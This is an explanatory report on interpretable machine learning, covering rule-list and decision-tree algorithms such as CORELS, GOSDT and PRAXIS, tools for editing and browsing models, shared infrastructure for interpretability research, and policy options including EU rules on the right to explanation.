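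Suppose there are 1,000 people, 100 conditions, λ is 0.01 and the best score so far is 0.36. CORELS tries two opening rules, which apply to 800 people and get 345 of them wrong. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, since the first rule that fits a person is final. Any list with this opening therefore scores at least:

0.345 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.365

That is worse than 0.36 even if the list gets the other 200 people right. One short calculation therefore rules out both the opening and the 922,180 longer lists, of up to five rules, that begin with it.

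Now suppose the opening rules misclassified only 335 people. The bound is 0.355, so the two-rule list could still be the best. But any longer list has at least one more rule, and the penalty for that rule raises the bound to 0.365, so CORELS scores the two-rule list and doesn't extend it.

If the opening got 320 wrong, a three-rule list could in principle score 0.35. But suppose 30 of the remaining 200 people match on every condition, and police rearrested 18 of them but not the other 12. Any rule list must give all 30 the same prediction, so it will get at least 12 of them wrong. The bound rises to 0.362, and CORELS again stops extending the list.

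CORELS also ignores any rule that applies to fewer than 10 of the 1,000 people, because such a rule can't improve accuracy by a full percentage point. The same five rules can go in 120 orders, but every order leaves the same people for later rules, so CORELS needs to extend only the best one.

The remaining work is fast because CORELS stores each condition as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per person. To find whom a new rule would catch, it compares that string with one that marks everyone the earlier rules missed. A processor can do this for dozens of people in one operation. CORELS also saves the bound for each opening so that it doesn't have to recount earlier mistakes. If an opening has a bound of 0.34 and a third rule gets 10 more people wrong, the new bound is 0.34 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36.

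CORELS examined 28 million rule lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop, using records of 6,907 people from Broward County and 122 conditions. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and that checking up to ten rules would take 21 million years. When they removed the bound based on identical people, the program hadn't finished after two hours.

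Faster processors helped too. The same calculation would have taken an estimated 13.5 days on a 1984 computer. This may partly explain why greedy methods became standard.

The price of a rule has a large effect on the running time. These are average results for predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and searched, using 46 conditions and about 51,000 training records:

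| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

Most of the time is spent proving that a list is the best possible. Someone who only wants a good list can stop early, but won't know whether a better one exists.

### From lists to trees

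A decision tree also asks yes/no questions, but the next question depends on the last answer. A tree five questions deep can contain up to 31 questions. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four with only 20 yes/no features. Finding the best tree is "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

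Numerical features make the search larger. A program has to turn income into questions such as "is it above $40,000?", and 5,000 different incomes in the data allow 4,999 such questions. Some programs save time by considering fewer thresholds. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) constructed a dataset on which one popular shortcut lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

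Lin and colleagues' algorithm, GOSDT, saves time by reusing results. When a tree splits people by a yes-or-no question, each group becomes a separate problem. Different series of questions can lead to the same group, and GOSDT solves the problem for that group only once. They report that it was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods on data with numerical features.

Later researchers gave up some certainty for speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a version of GOSDT that uses a black-box model to make guesses, for example about which thresholds are worth considering. On the COMPAS and FICO data, this version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial product from the company Interpretable AI. Progress on black-box models can therefore make transparent models faster to build.

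SPLIT, the algorithm from Babbar and colleagues, searches thoroughly near the top of a decision tree and greedily near the bottom. A poor choice near the bottom does little harm because it affects few people and few questions remain. SPLIT is more than 100 times faster than the leading exact methods, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

The newest of these algorithms, PRAXIS, searches for the whole Rashomon set of trees. It first sets a limit slightly above the best score it has found. For each possible question, it completes the tree with a faster method and drops the question if the tree's score is over the limit. This can discard a question that would have led to a good tree, but on datasets where an exact method could also finish, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the good trees on average.

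The table compares PRAXIS with SORTeD, an exact method, for trees up to five questions deep:

| Dataset | Rows | Yes/no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Home-equity loans | 2,502 | 65 | 0.4 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11 million | 84 | 40 minutes | Did not finish |

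Heile and colleagues, who designed PRAXIS, used a λ of 0.02 here, which favours small trees and makes the search easier. With a λ of 0.005 on a dataset of news articles, PRAXIS still found the best tree in under three minutes, while an exact program called STreeD took more than 20 hours.

Exact methods are improving as well. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, made STreeD up to 121 times faster by merging identical records. With ten yes/no features and two possible outcomes, there are at most 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048 different records, so a bank with a million customers needs to process at most 2,048 rows, each with a count attached. Merging doesn't reduce the number of possible trees, however, so extra features and deeper trees still require much more computation. When Tu and Fan went deeper than four questions, methods that used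 every feature hit time or memory limits.

This progress owes a lot to a few people. Rudin and Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist now at the University of British Columbia, helped develop CORELS, GOSDT, SPLIT and PRAXIS. Public agencies, including the US Department of Energy and Canada's science and engineering research council, supported the work on PRAXIS. Long-term public funding of a small group seems to have greatly reduced the computing needed to build transparent models, though a field that depends on so few people is fragile.

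### Scores that people can add up

Doctors and courts often use scoring systems, which give whole-number points for a few facts. Rudin describes one with five facts, which estimates the chance that police will arrest someone again within three years of release. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. Two points mean a risk of 73.1%. The full table of risks follows the logistic function:

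risk = σ(points − 1)

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights is quicker, but it can ruin the model. If five features each have a weight of 0.4, for example, all of them round to zero. Searching whole numbers directly is slow because 20 features with points from −5 to 5 already give 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, combinations.

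In the police data, a proper search for a simple model did better than simplifying a large one. Another research team had started with a model of 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights. To find about as many weapons, officers would have had to search more than 30% of the people in the data with this score, but fewer than 25% with the best CORELS list.

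### A cheaper route through curves

Explainable boosting machines add up one curve per feature. The training program can adjust each curve gradually, so it doesn't have to search for a short model.

Suppose a model currently predicts a 20% default rate for borrowers with accounts less than four years old, but the actual rate was 30%. The program raises the account-age curve over that range by a small fraction of the correction needed. Then it moves on to the next feature, such as missed payments, and makes a small correction to the errors that remain. It cycles through all the features, often thousands of times.

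The steps are small so that the model doesn't attribute all of a pattern to the first feature when other features share it. For example, borrowers with new accounts may also miss more payments. If the program corrected the account-age curve completely in one step, it would leave little of the shared pattern for the missed-payments curve. Many small steps spread the effect across both curves.

With 100 features and 5,000 rounds, the program makes 500,000 small, easy corrections. It can then add contributions from pairs of features. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so it screens them quickly and keeps only a few.

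Explainable boosting machines are slightly less accurate than the best boosted trees, as the leaderboard showed, and training one does not prove that it is the best model of its kind. They also save computing time partly by producing models with more for people to read. A lender using 100 features, for example, has 100 curves to check.

### The cost of people's time

*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives two reasons besides computing why interpretable models can take longer to build. People often don't know at first what "interpretable" should mean for their problem, and may need several meetings with experts to decide. Building a readable model also tends to expose faults in the data, which the team then has to fix. Transparency is only partly responsible for this extra work, because the data would have the same faults if the team used a black box.

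CORELS took seconds to find the three rearrest rules, but its designers had already made many decisions. The original records put everyone under 25 in one age group. The team replaced this with narrower groups, such as 18 to 20, without which the algorithm could not have found its rule about men of that age. The team also let each rule combine at most two facts and chose the value of λ. It first included race, then dropped it after finding that none of the best lists used it. A careless team could have made these choices badly.

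PRAXIS may save some of this time. Experts often can't state all their requirements in advance, but they can recognize what they dislike when they see it. If a loan officer objects to a tree because it uses an applicant's postcode, an analyst with the whole Rashomon set can filter out the trees that use postcodes instead of adding a constraint and starting again, as they would have to with only one tree.

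Language models can probably reduce the time further. They can write the code that turns raw records into features, suggest age groups and draft sensible constraints, such as a rule that more missed payments should never lower the predicted risk. An expert still has to check the suggestions. In the New York grid project, a language model might have flagged the reliance on neutral cables, as the electricity company did, but somebody would still have had to trace the flaw in the database. Language models will probably save the most time on routine coding and the least on problems that only people inside the organisation know about.

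### Is the effort worth it?

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, analyst and computer time costs less than having a flawed or overly complicated model. She gives no figures, and whether this is true depends heavily on how many decisions the model will make.

Suppose a transparent model needs an extra $150,000 of expert time, and each wrong loan decision costs the lender $2,000. The model pays for itself if it prevents 75 wrong decisions. For a lender with 20,000 applications a year, that is less than 0.4% of a year's decisions, so finding one serious fault in the data could cover the cost. A lender with 500 applications a year would have to prevent mistakes in 15% of them, which is much less likely. If language models halved the expert time, the small lender would still need to prevent mistakes in 7.5% of its applications.

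A black box can also be the better financial choice for a large lender. If it got one more decision right in every 100, it would save $400,000 a year for the lender with 20,000 applications. To justify the transparent model, reading it would have to reveal faults that would cost the lender more than that. A transparent model can also be harder to justify for fraud detection if it needs rebuilding every month, because the experts may have to review its features and constraints each time.

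Black boxes have hidden costs too. Rudin points out that if a lender adds post-hoc explanations, its staff must troubleshoot two models instead of one. But black boxes are also getting cheaper to set up. A tabular foundation model needs no further training on a bank's own records, so the difference in cost between transparent models and black boxes may have shrunk less than the speed of PRAXIS suggests.

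Rudin and her colleagues accept that some uses, such as advertising, don't need interpretable models. The case for them is stronger in parole decisions, where preventing even one wrongful extra year in prison could justify $150,000 of expert time. But because the prisoner suffers the harm, it may not appear in the budget of whoever chooses the model.

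## What would make transparency tools easier to use?

A fast algorithm helps only people who can find it, run it and understand its output. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods to describe a recent project and say why they chose their method. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason for choosing the method | Share of 34 users |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
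| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |
| Friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% |

Of the 34 people, 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 said they had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Only four said they couldn't find ready-made software that was easy to use. There was also little agreement on what to use. The 24 people who had used methods that score the importance of each input named 16 different methods.

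Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Six of them cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice. Seven said the method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 post-hoc users. This is encouraging for interpretable models, but the nine would not include people who tried one and gave up.

The survey had only 34 respondents, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share who choose tools for ease of use could be anywhere from about 37% to 69%. They were not a random sample, since about 71% were academics and only six worked in industry. People who like explanations may also have been more likely to respond. The results are therefore a weak guide to how analysts in banks choose their tools.

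### The same commands for both kinds of model

Many people who work with tabular data use scikit-learn, a free Python library in which nearly every model has the same two commands, one for training and one for prediction. An analyst can replace a linear model with a random forest by changing one name in the code. Two free packages, InterpretML and imodels, let people train interpretable models with the same commands, which partly addresses Rudin's complaint about toolkits. *InterpretML* (2019) lists ease of comparison as a design principle, so interpretable models and post-hoc methods share one interface in the package.

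Suppose an analyst has FICO's home-equity records and needs a model that predicts default and gives reasons for each refusal. The analyst could train an XGBoost model and explain it with the package described in *dalex* (2020), which works with models from several libraries, or train an explainable boosting machine in InterpretML.

| Step | XGBoost with dalex | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
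| 1 | Split the records into training and test rows | Same |
| 2 | Train the model | Same |
| 3 | Measure its accuracy on the test rows | Same |
| 4 | Wrap the model and data in an "explainer" | Not needed |
| 5 | Run an explanation method on each refusal | Read off each feature's contribution |
| 6 | Test whether the explanations match the model | Not needed |
| 7 | Show a loan officer the explanations and deal with objections | Show a loan officer the curves and deal with objections |

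The black box takes seven steps and the interpretable model takes five. In both cases, the analyst has to choose the model's settings and decide how to handle the loan officer's objections. With the black box, the analyst also has to choose an explanation method, choose its settings and decide how to test it, which makes five decisions in total. With the interpretable model, the only other decision is how many pairs of features to include, which makes three.

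Survey respondents had difficulty with the extra decisions that a black box requires. In the survey, 44.1% couldn't judge quality, 26.5% were unsure how to choose a method's settings, and 23.5% didn't know which method to choose.

This count makes the interpretable model look a little easier to use than it is, because the steps aren't equally long and step 7 could mean discussing 23 curves. An analyst in a hurry can also skip step 6, and the black box then takes only one more step than the interpretable model.

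Nobody seems to have measured whether shared commands lead organisations to build more interpretable models. They might, since ease was the most common reason given in the survey for choosing a method. Documentation also matters, and it can go out of date. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the package's guide to the method, describes these models as often matching the best black boxes in accuracy, but tabular foundation models have since surpassed them in accuracy.

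### Correcting a curve by hand

If the loan officer objects to a curve, the analyst may have to drop the feature or retrain the model. GAM Changer, a free tool, lets people edit the curve directly. They can flatten part of it, smooth out a bump, force it to keep rising or remove the feature's effect.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports a trial in which seven data scientists, four of them from finance, used a tool to edit a model that predicted whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. After an eight-minute tutorial and some practice, they rated the tool an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for being enjoyable.

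The tool meets a need, since all seven participants had seen curves at work that made no sense to them. Two had to remove such patterns because US lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, and one described applicants who phoned to demand an explanation. Their existing fixes included dropping features and training many models until one showed the expected trends. But the trial shows little about beginners, because the researchers recruited participants from the message board of a package for building these models, and all of them already used such models at work. It also didn't test whether the edited models made better decisions.

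Editing can remove a dangerous pattern from a model, as it did in one that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, probably because they get treatment sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have turned away people with asthma who needed care. A physician and several researchers saw the pattern and removed it, but they might never have noticed it in a black box.

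It isn't always obvious which patterns are faults, though. In the LendingClub model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as a borrower's debts went from 0% to 3% of income. Although this looks wrong, five of the seven participants in the trial thought it made sense, because people with no debts may have little experience of repaying loans. One suggested task in the trial was to raise the score of people with almost no debt, and an analyst who did that on instinct could have made the model worse.

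### Choosing among a thousand trees

An analyst could instead use a program such as PRAXIS and pick a tree from the Rashomon set, but few analysts would want to read thousands of trees one by one.

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for browsing decision trees and applies it to 1,365 trees that predict rearrest from the COMPAS data. The tool draws the trees as rings, with the first question in the innermost ring and each later question one ring further out. More than half of the trees start by asking about prior crimes. Filtering the trees shows that all of them use prior crimes, but 33 use neither age nor sex. Users can also open several trees side by side, save a favourite and record why they chose it.

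However, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the tool with two imaginary users, so it is unclear whether court staff would find it manageable or choose well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes human interaction as arguably the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning and proposes displays of this kind as the solution. Progress on the displays has been slower than on the algorithms. *VAR* (2025) counts only a handful of visual tools for exploring Rashomon sets, and *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly studied which of the many good models to show users.

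*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a newer dashboard that works with software for automatically training many kinds of model. For each person in the data, it can show the range of predictions from all the models that perform about equally well. Suppose those models put one applicant's risk of default anywhere between 10% and 40%, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. The data aren't enough to decide that case, so the lender has good reason to have a person review it.

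Being able to choose among equally accurate trees also creates an opportunity for abuse. A lender could search a thousand of them for the one that would let it refuse the customers it least wants, then defend the choice by pointing out that the tree is as accurate as the others. Written reasons for the choice would help an auditor spot this, but only if the lender is honest.

### Shared computers for studying large networks

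Researchers who study the internals of large neural networks often can't run them. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many chips in several machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. More capable models were available to download, so cost and engineering difficulty were probably part of the reason researchers used weaker ones.

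The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share the hardware. A researcher uses NNsight, a free library, to write an experiment on an ordinary computer. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's machines, where the model is already loaded. The machines carry out the operations while the model runs and send back only the results the researcher asked for. Many people can use the same copy of the model because no experiment changes it permanently.

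In one example, a researcher increases the activation of three neurons in a small Llama model, which makes it complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code with NNsight and six with the standard method. Sharing models through NDIF saves more time than the shorter code does. On a researcher's own machines, loading time grows almost in proportion to the model's size, while on NDIF it is negligible. Sending the experiment over a network causes a short delay, so in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests NDIF was faster only for models with at least 3 billion weights.

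The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million for NDIF, somewhat more than Oregon State University received from DARPA's XAI programme. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists hardware that adds up to 32 GPUs, and counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or the NNsight library. That works out at about $82,000 of grant money per paper. The cost of NDIF's contribution to each paper is hard to judge, because some researchers probably ran NNsight on their own machines, and others might have managed without NDIF. The project also runs training courses, and more papers will follow. Still, $9 million is a modest price for a service that many research teams can use.

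Access is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who can't program can use Workbench, a website for running experiments, but they still need to know what to look for. Orgad and colleagues list technical complexity among the main barriers to using interpretability research, because users must understand both a model's internals and specialised software.

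NDIF also can't offer closed models such as Claude. Its largest models include Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which are well behind the frontier models of late 2026. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could offer the same kind of access to their own models without giving away the weights. If companies did this, NDIF's approach would do much more to address claim (c).

### Letting AI agents do the work

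AI agents can already write the code for all seven steps of the credit example. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had agents invent new kinds of interpretable model. They gave coding agents, including Claude Code, a program that builds a simple model and told them to keep rewriting the program. After each change, the agent received two scores. One measured how well the models predicted numerical outcomes on 65 tabular datasets. The other measured how often a language model could answer questions about a trained model from a printed description alone.

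For example, the description might include this formula:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One possible question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other two inputs are 0. The right answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97.

The table compares one of the agents' inventions with two existing methods on 157 questions that the agents had not seen during development. Accuracy rank runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

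| Model | Questions answered correctly | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a tabular foundation model) | 17% | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM (designed by an agent) | 71% | 0.19 |
| Linear regression | 69% | 0.60 or worse |

The new model was almost as accurate as the foundation model and slightly easier for a language model to read than linear regression. When Singh and colleagues gave ten of the new models to AI agents that analyse data, the agents' scores on 13 research questions rose by between 8% and 73%, depending on the agent. Three months of a $100 subscription would cover a repeat of the Claude Code experiments.

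These results have limits. Each dataset had at most 1,000 rows and 50 features, and a language model graded the agents' analyses. More importantly, Singh and colleagues designed their models for AI agents to read, and tested readability on a language model instead of on people. A person might find HingeEBM much harder to follow than a linear formula. If only an AI agent could read a credit model, borrowers would again depend on someone else's explanation of it.

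AI also saves labour in mechanistic interpretability. Sparse autoencoders find far too many features for people to describe, so researchers use language models to describe them. Somebody then has to check the descriptions, which can be unreliable, as Anthropic's small test with lookalike features suggested.

*DECODE* (2026) presents a tool that makes this checking easier. An expert labels some of the failures by type, such as a description that misses the context, and a classifier gradually learns to sort the others. One expert who had done such checks in spreadsheets said the tool would have been much more convenient. But all the experts struggled with the stage that needed the finest distinctions, and they found it tiring to choose how confident the classifier should be. Automation has moved some of the work from writing descriptions to checking them, and the checking still takes expert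 judgement.

### Easy to run, easy to misread

*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, added post-hoc explanations and called the result explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations.

The two most popular methods, SHAP and LIME, both have easy-to-use libraries. Of the 102 papers that used the SHAP library alone, 10 evaluated the explanations, compared with 16 of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method. This fits the worry that easy tools encourage people to skip evaluation, although people who invent a method also have more reason to test it. The review covered only open-access papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, so the figures may not hold for other methods.

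The practitioner survey supports this. Five of the 34 post-hoc users hadn't checked their explanations but expected them to be correct because they matched what they already believed. That is a poor test, because a loan officer who expects missed payments to matter most will readily accept an explanation that ranks them first, even if the model relied on something else.

Most respondents said that explanations had helped them, but this is weak evidence that they understood the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. People can also misunderstand interpretable models. Someone could read the pneumonia model's asthma pattern correctly and still conclude that asthma protects people.

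Editing tools can be misused. One participant in the GAM Changer trial warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". *GAM Changer* (2021) describes two safeguards, constant feedback on the effects of an edit and a record of changes that users can reverse. In the pneumonia example, the feedback showed that raising the risk scores of patients over 100 cut accuracy by 0.0004 and produced two more false alarms among the 28 patients affected, who were disproportionately women. A participant from the trial thought the record would be useful to auditors, though it can't prevent a bad edit unless someone reads it.

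Software can also make it harder to confuse a model with an explanation of it. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (2023) describes a package with one command for reading interpretable models and another for explaining any model, including black boxes. The first command doesn't work on black boxes, so an analyst can tell from the command's name whether the output is the model's own formula or a post-hoc explanation.

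Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for research papers. Its items are a precise definition of what the explanation should achieve, claims that an experiment could disprove, a test of whether the explanation matches the model, a concrete use, and a trial with real users in the intended setting. Reviewers could apply it immediately, but it wouldn't reach analysts who use SHAP but don't write papers.

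A software library could test every explanation automatically and print the result beside it, but choosing the test is difficult. Researchers have devised several, and a method can pass one test and fail another. One test changes the inputs that an explanation marks as important, and another retrains the model without them. Until researchers know which tests predict better decisions in a task such as lending, analysts could put too much trust in an automatic test result.

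## Which policies could shift research investment?

Better software makes transparent methods cheaper to use, but a company that earns more from a secret model still has little reason to switch. Governments can create demand for transparent models by restricting black boxes or by preferring transparent products when they buy, which gives companies a reason to fund the research themselves. Governments can also fund the research directly. Rudin proposes two rules that would create demand and one way to provide direct funding. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposes a similar mix for frontier models in its memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

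### A ban on unnecessary black boxes

Rudin's stronger proposal is a mandate that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model that performs equally well exists. She suggests that selling a black box anyway could count as a form of false advertising. She thinks the mandate could at least stop companies from selling secret models that predict reoffending, and possibly secret credit scores.

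The threat of losing a market would change what companies fund. A company planning to spend $5 million on a secret rearrest score would risk a university team publishing an equally accurate rule list a year later and ending its sales. It would be safer to look for a readable model first. Some owners could comply without any research, though. The owner of COMPAS could probably do so by publishing the formula, but it would lose its licence fees.

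A regulator would have to decide when two models perform equally well. Suppose it tests both on 10,000 past loans, and the black box makes 1,900 mistakes while the interpretable model makes 1,950. They disagree on 600 loans, of which the black box gets 325 right and the interpretable model 275. If the models were equally accurate, chance would usually produce a gap of no more than 1.96 × √600, or about 48, so the gap of 50 is probably real. With only 1,000 test loans and 60 disagreements, the gap would be about 5 and chance could easily produce 15, so the regulator couldn't tell whether one model was more accurate.

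Under a strict reading of the mandate, the seller in the larger test could keep its black box because of a lead of half a percentage point. That would give companies a reason to spend more on making black boxes slightly more accurate, which is the opposite of what Rudin wants. A strict mandate would also ban fewer products than it would have in 2018, because tabular foundation models now beat the best interpretable models on nearly every dataset in the leaderboard comparison. A regulator could instead ban any black box that leads by less than, say, two percentage points, but lenders and hospitals would then have to accept some extra mistakes, and the regulator would need evidence that readability justifies those mistakes.

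### Making sellers report the comparison

Under Rudin's weaker proposal, an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers could still buy the black box, but they would know how its accuracy compared with that of the interpretable methods.

Suppose a company wants to sell the black box above, with its 1,900 mistakes, to a bank that decides 10,000 applications a year. The company has the data, so it builds the comparison model as well. These invented results show how much its choices could matter:

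| Comparison model | Mistakes in 10,000 loans | Black box's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, carefully tuned | 1,950 | 0.5 points |
| Additive model, default settings | 2,000 | 1 point |
| The same, without the extra columns the company created for its black box | 2,150 | 2.5 points |
| A 1984-style decision tree, also without those columns | 2,400 | 5 points |

Every row could accurately report a test the company ran. If each mistake costs the bank $2,000, the black box saves $100,000 a year according to the first row and $1 million according to the last. A bank that valued being able to read its model at $300,000 a year would choose the additive model after seeing the first row and the black box after seeing the last. The company could also insist on a comparison model with only three rules, or choose a measure of accuracy on which its product does best.

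Rudin expects fear of criticism to make companies use interpretable methods carefully. This works only if critics can show that a better model was possible, which requires data that a bank can't publish. The bank could build a comparison model itself, but Rudin notes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do so. An independent laboratory could build one under a confidentiality agreement. Preferably, the regulator would choose the laboratory and the seller would pay.

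A regulator could also keep some test records secret and let outside teams submit interpretable models for scoring. If a team's model beat the seller's comparison model by more than one percentage point, the seller would pay the team $50,000. A seller that had made an honest effort would rarely have to pay, and researchers skilled at building interpretable models would have a new source of income.

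The reports would also help settle claim (a), because a few thousand honest comparisons would show which tasks readable models can do accurately enough. The reporting rule would therefore be useful even if it changed no purchases.

### Governments as customers

The Federation of American Scientists wants US agencies to favour more interpretable systems when they buy advanced AI for high-stakes work. It suggests, for example, counting poor understanding of a system as a cost when comparing bids.

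For example, an agency might receive a bid of $1 million for an opaque system and $1.15 million for one that its engineers understand better. Suppose the opaque system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $5 million, and the other has a 4% chance. The expected losses are $500,000 and $200,000, which brings the totals to $1.5 million and $1.35 million. If the agency compared these totals, it would choose the system with the higher price, and suppliers would have a reason to fund research that lowers the chance of hidden faults.

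Nobody can yet estimate those percentages for a frontier model. The Federation concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently hard. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, could start developing measures, though this may be premature. Without good measures, a company might win contracts by publishing impressive interpretability research that has little to do with the product it sells.

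Procurement rules are much easier to use for small models. Courts are public bodies, so a state could require any vendor selling its courts a rearrest score to publish the full formula. The requirement would place no new duties on private lenders or hospitals, and it would directly cover the market where COMPAS is sold.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a "toolbox" to guide agencies in buying AI. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed this idea in *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. The plan also told agencies to buy only from developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias". The Federation called this standard vague and urged the government to focus instead on making systems more transparent and explainable.

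### What European law requires

Neither of the European Union's two main laws on this subject contains a rule like Rudin's mandate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It also entitles people to meaningful information about how such a decision was reached.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a federation of consumer groups, describes how the EU's Court of Justice applied the right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman wanted a small amount of credit for a phone contract, but an algorithm rated her financially unreliable. The company refused to explain the decision, partly citing trade secrecy. The court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that had actually produced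 her result.

The AI Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include judging creditworthiness, pricing life insurance and sorting job applications.

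In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These are the current dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Explain automated decisions (GDPR) | Already in force |
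| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act) | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain individual decisions that rely on high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the same requirements for AI in products such as medical devices (AI Act) | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, according to the legal text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are postponed, so a rejected borrower probably can't rely on it until December 2027. Even then, the high-risk requirements will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

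Article 86 is also missing from the list of duties for which the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, so penalties for breaching it seem to depend on national rules. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR takes priority for many automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

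The European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which the campaign group EDRi (2026) describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing rule remains in force.

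### Does a duty to explain reward readable models?

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, justifies new rules partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. But a company can respond to a duty to explain by keeping its black box and adding a post-hoc explanation, which is usually cheaper than building a new model. The duty may therefore increase spending on post-hoc methods and worsen the imbalance in claim (b).

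Whether a legal right to an explanation shifts investment toward transparent models depends on how good the explanation has to be. Rudin complained that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling may have raised the standard, since it concerns the procedure that actually produced the result. A lender that scores applicants with a table of points can show them the relevant rows. A lender that uses a simpler model to approximate its black box is describing a different procedure, and a strict court might reject that explanation. If courts took this view, black boxes would carry a legal risk that transparent models don't.

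BEUC wants companies to provide explanations without being asked. A duty to explain every refusal would favour readable models more than a duty to explain on request, because companies would have to produce many more explanations. Suppose a lender refuses 5,000 people a year and 2% of them ask why. Staff could check 100 post-hoc explanations by hand, but they would struggle to check 5,000. With a readable model, every explanation comes straight from the formula, so the extra 4,900 would cost the lender very little.

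Some companies would prefer to give counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". Rudin objects that what counts as the smallest change may differ from person to person. One borrower might easily repay $1,000, while another would find it easier to increase their income, and the lender's data may not show which change is easier for a given borrower.

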